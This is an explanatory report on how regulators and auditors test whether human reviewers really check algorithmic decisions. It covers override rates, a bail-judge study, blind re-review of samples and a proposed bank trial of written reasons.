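### What regulators recommend

| Rule or guidance | Reviewer's reasons | Uncertainty about each case |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No mention | No mention |
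| GDPR, Article 22 | No mention | No mention |
| UK test of human involvement | No mention | No mention |
| California's definition | No mention | No mention |
| EDPS | Operators might have to explain rejections | Recommends confidence scores |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consultation text | Reviewers should be able to justify accepting or rejecting | Asks whether the screen shows a reliability score |
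| UK Information Commissioner | Organisations should analyse why reviewers accept or reject | Staff should understand confidence intervals and error bars |

The EDPS's September 2025 paper, which offers no legal interpretation, mentions explanations only for rejected outputs. A bank that copied this would make it easier to accept an output than to override it. As an alternative, the EDPS suggests having the operator record a decision before seeing the system's. It also recommends checking more cases where the system's confidence is low.

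Under the Dutch consultation text, reviewers should learn in training to justify accepting an AI decision as well as rejecting one. The text also warns that a reviewer can learn little from a risk score of 0.5 without knowing what it is based on and how it compares with other scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance calls for real authority to override, documented policies, and monitoring with measures such as override rates.

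The UK Information Commissioner's guidance on AI, written before the 2025 Act, gives the strongest official argument for recording reasons when reviewers accept a system's output as well as when they override it. It warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may legally count as solely automated. A log of overrides alone would omit the acceptances, which are the decisions most open to this challenge.

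Barot's review for the CNIL is research rather than formal guidance. Barot notes that the prospect of being held responsible for an error can push people to follow the algorithm, so making reviewers more responsible could lead them to defer to it more. Having little time to decide can also push people to follow the algorithm.

### What an override rate can show

Spain's police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS cites an external audit that found officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. It comments that this figure may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about whether officers exercise their own judgement.

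An agreement rate does set a limit on how many errors reviewers can have caught:

largest possible share of errors caught = override rate ÷ the system's error rate

Officers who changed VioGén's rating in 5% of cases could have corrected at most half of its errors if it was wrong in 10% of cases, but all of them if it was wrong in 2%. The 95% agreement rate therefore means little without VioGén's error rate, which is hard to measure. If a woman receives police protection because her rating is high and no attack follows, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

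An auditor could learn more by giving a random sample of the same cases to officers who have not seen the tool's ratings. If their ratings matched the tool's 93% of the time, the officers who saw the tool's ratings would be deferring very little, and the 95% would mostly reflect real agreement. If the match were only 70%, seeing the rating would have changed the outcome in about a quarter of cases. The auditor would still have to find out whether those changes were improvements.

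### Ninety per cent of the judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied whether bail judges in a large American city made better decisions when they overrode a risk tool's recommendations. Between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases with the tool's help. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one, or 18% of all its recommendations.

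A judge can override the tool because she wants to release fewer people than it recommends, or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. To separate these two reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen which 83% to release.

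Some of the people the algorithm would have released stayed in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. Depending on whether one assumes they would all have behaved well or all badly, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues got a much narrower answer because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. Suppose judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see 14% of those they release miss court or get arrested again, and judges who release 90% see 15%. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100% suggests about 16% for the whole group, including those in jail. The researchers repeated this for many score cutoffs.

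The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. A judge could make many good overrides and still do worse than the algorithm by making slightly more bad ones, so these results do not mean that 90% of overrides were mistakes.

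The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for similar kinds of defendants, so an auditor who looked only at override rates could not have told them apart. Their reasons might have revealed more. In a survey, the less accurate judges reported giving far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. But the survey asked about their decisions in general, and a judge who had to write a reason in each case, for others to read, might not mention race.

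The law allowed these judges to pursue only one goal, preventing missed court dates and new arrests, and the study measures accuracy by that goal. Its results were similar under different definitions of misconduct and for different groups of defendants. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, though, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show how well a particular judge did, so a bank that grades a loan officer on the outcomes of his last thirty overrides will mostly be measuring luck.

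Banks also lack outcomes for the applicants they reject. A bank could use the researchers' method if it assigned files to officers at random and some officers approved many more applicants than others, though it might have to wait years for the results.

### Time per case and copied reasons

Logs of how long each review took are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. If a careful reader needs at least four minutes for a file and an officer confirms it eight seconds after opening it, he almost certainly did not review it. But a file left open for twenty minutes doesn't prove that he read it, since he may have been doing something else. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says no one length of time is right for every decision, and suggests going through the process several times with reviewers to estimate how long they need. If a bank enforced a minimum time, some officers would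 wait it out and then click without reading.

Short reviews can also result more from management's policies than from the reviewers themselves. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched income records to find supposed welfare overpayments, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices. The EDPS reports that many staff processed the notices without proper review because policies and targets rewarded volume.

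Software can easily count copied reasons, but an officer may honestly repeat a reason, for example when thirty applicants all have too little income for the loan. An auditor could instead test whether the reasons are specific to their cases by placing each file among four similar ones and asking a colleague to pick the one that matches the written reason. If the colleague does no better than random guessing, which would succeed one time in five, the reasons contain almost nothing about the individual cases. This test would still miss an AI-drafted reason that was specific to the case.

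A written reason is more useful when the auditor can compare it with other records. If an officer writes that the payslips support the model's recommendation, but the log shows that he never opened them, the auditor can tell that the review did not happen as described. The officer may believe what he wrote, since the pilots in the flight simulator also remembered evidence that had not been there.

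### A second look without the AI's answer

To find out how many wrong outputs reviewers accepted, an auditor needs someone new to decide a sample of the accepted cases again. The new reviewer should see neither the AI's answer nor the first reviewer's decision, or she may defer to them too. The EDPS calls this arrangement, in which two people judge a case independently, the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle".

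She will make mistakes too, so her disagreements are not a direct count of errors. For decisions with two possible answers, suppose she would disagree with 70% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If she disagrees with 15% of the sample, then

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = (0.15 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) ≈ 8%

The bank could measure the 70% and the 10% by including cases with known answers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends a similar method, which it calls "mystery shopping", of planting misleading outputs.

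Small samples give imprecise estimates. With 200 files, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 0% to 17%. With 2,000 files, the range narrows to between about 6% and 11%, but reviewing them at twenty minutes each would take 667 hours. The audit will also miss any error that the second reviewer repeats, such as trusting a forged payslip.

The EDPS also warns that review of a sample usually comes after the decisions have taken effect, when the harm may already have happened, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no correction. If the system does badly for a small group, a random sample may contain too few people from that group for anyone to notice, so the EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups.

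Complaints and appeals can reveal some of these errors, and the Dutch authority advises organisations to count both. A low number is weak reassurance, however, because an applicant who doesn't know a model was involved has little reason to complain about it.

### A trial of written reasons

A bank could use the same tools to run the experiment missing from the research on justification requirements. It would randomly assign each file to one of three rules: the officer writes no reason, a reason only when overriding the AI, or a reason for every decision. The officer should see the rule before opening the file, so that the rule can affect how he reads it.

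If the rule changed from file to file, an officer who had just explained ten decisions might read the eleventh more carefully even if it needed no reason, which would hide part of the effect. A better design would have each officer work under one rule for a few weeks and then switch to the other, in random order, so that each officer's decisions under the two rules could still be compared.

The researchers must know the right answers for some files. Past loans are not ideal for this, because a sensible loan can go bad and a reckless one can be repaid. The bank should instead use errors that a careful reader could find in the file, such as an income figure the model misread. For each rule, the researchers would count the wrong outputs officers accepted and the right outputs they rejected. The table shows invented results for each rule, based on 1,000 files, 100 of which have wrong outputs.

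| Reason required for | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Errors in final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| Overriding only | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Every decision | 40 | 36 | 76 |

The rule on giving reasons can change a bank's costs, even though the final column alone suggests it makes no difference. Suppose every output was a recommendation to approve a loan, and that turning away a good customer costs one unit and a bad loan costs four. The total cost would be 227 units with no reasons required, 255 with reasons required for overriding, and 196 with reasons required for every decision.

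Comparing no reasons with reasons for every decision would show whether writing makes people think. If writing only takes effort, it should not favour either choice, and officers should accept about as many wrong outputs and reject about as many right ones as they do without it. If it makes them read more carefully, they should accept fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. In the invented results they reject more of both, which would suggest general suspicion rather than better judgement. Comparing reasons for every decision with reasons for overrides only would show how much a form that requires reasons only for overrides discourages correction.

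The trial would have to be large because wrong outputs are rare. Suppose officers normally catch 50% of them and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives the number of wrong outputs needed under each rule:

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

If one output in ten is wrong, the bank would need about 3,840 files per rule, or 11,520 in total. At twenty minutes each, the reviews would take 3,840 hours, or about 96 hours for each of 40 officers. If officers respond to the rules very differently, the bank would need more officers. Planting extra errors would reduce the number of files needed, but officers who encountered errors in a quarter of their files would probably be more alert than in normal work.

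The trial also has to detect small increases in wrongly rejected outputs, since a rise of 1.1 percentage points would cancel the gain from catching those extra errors. It should last long enough to compare the first month with later ones, because officers may write thoughtful reasons at first but later fall back on stock phrases like "income too irregular".

### Who gets the blame

All these records can harm the person who creates them. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they protect the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. An officer who let a bad output through can at least say that the bank gave him ninety seconds, but if he has typed "reviewed, income sufficient", the bank can use that note as evidence that the mistake was his.

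In Poland's employment service, for example, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help, and staff could correct the result. Their handbook stated that the system recorded every change. According to research cited by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". Staff rarely overrode the algorithm, though heavy workloads, poor training and managers who discouraged overrides also contributed to this.

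Having to give reasons may also put human judgement at a disadvantage. The Dutch authority imagines an interviewer who senses that a candidate lacks leadership, while an algorithm has given the candidate's cover letter a 9 for leadership. Because the score looks more like a reason than her impression does, she may start to doubt herself even if she is right.

The main reply is that the people affected are worse off without records. An applicant who learns that an officer declined her because of "irregular income" can send in a contract that proves her income is regular. If the file contains only the word "confirmed", she has nothing specific to contest, and a court cannot tell whether anyone considered her case. Records can also move blame away from reviewers. If thirty officers independently note that the model misreads parental leave, the fault clearly lies with the model and whoever failed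 to fix it.

This reply is convincing only if the record also covers what the organisation did. For each decision, the bank could store what the officer's screen showed, how many files he had that day and what his targets were. An investigator could then see that a bad loan he approved was his sixtieth file of the afternoon. The EDPS similarly wants investigators to ask why the system and its procedures let an error through, instead of why one person failed to stop it.

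Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that organisations should not punish reviewers for honest mistakes when they go against an algorithm, but should still be able to assess the quality of their work. It acknowledges that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly. A bank that uses written reasons to monitor reviewers could reduce that risk by examining acceptances as closely as overrides, unlike in Poland, where staff did not have to explain why they left a wrong profile unchanged.
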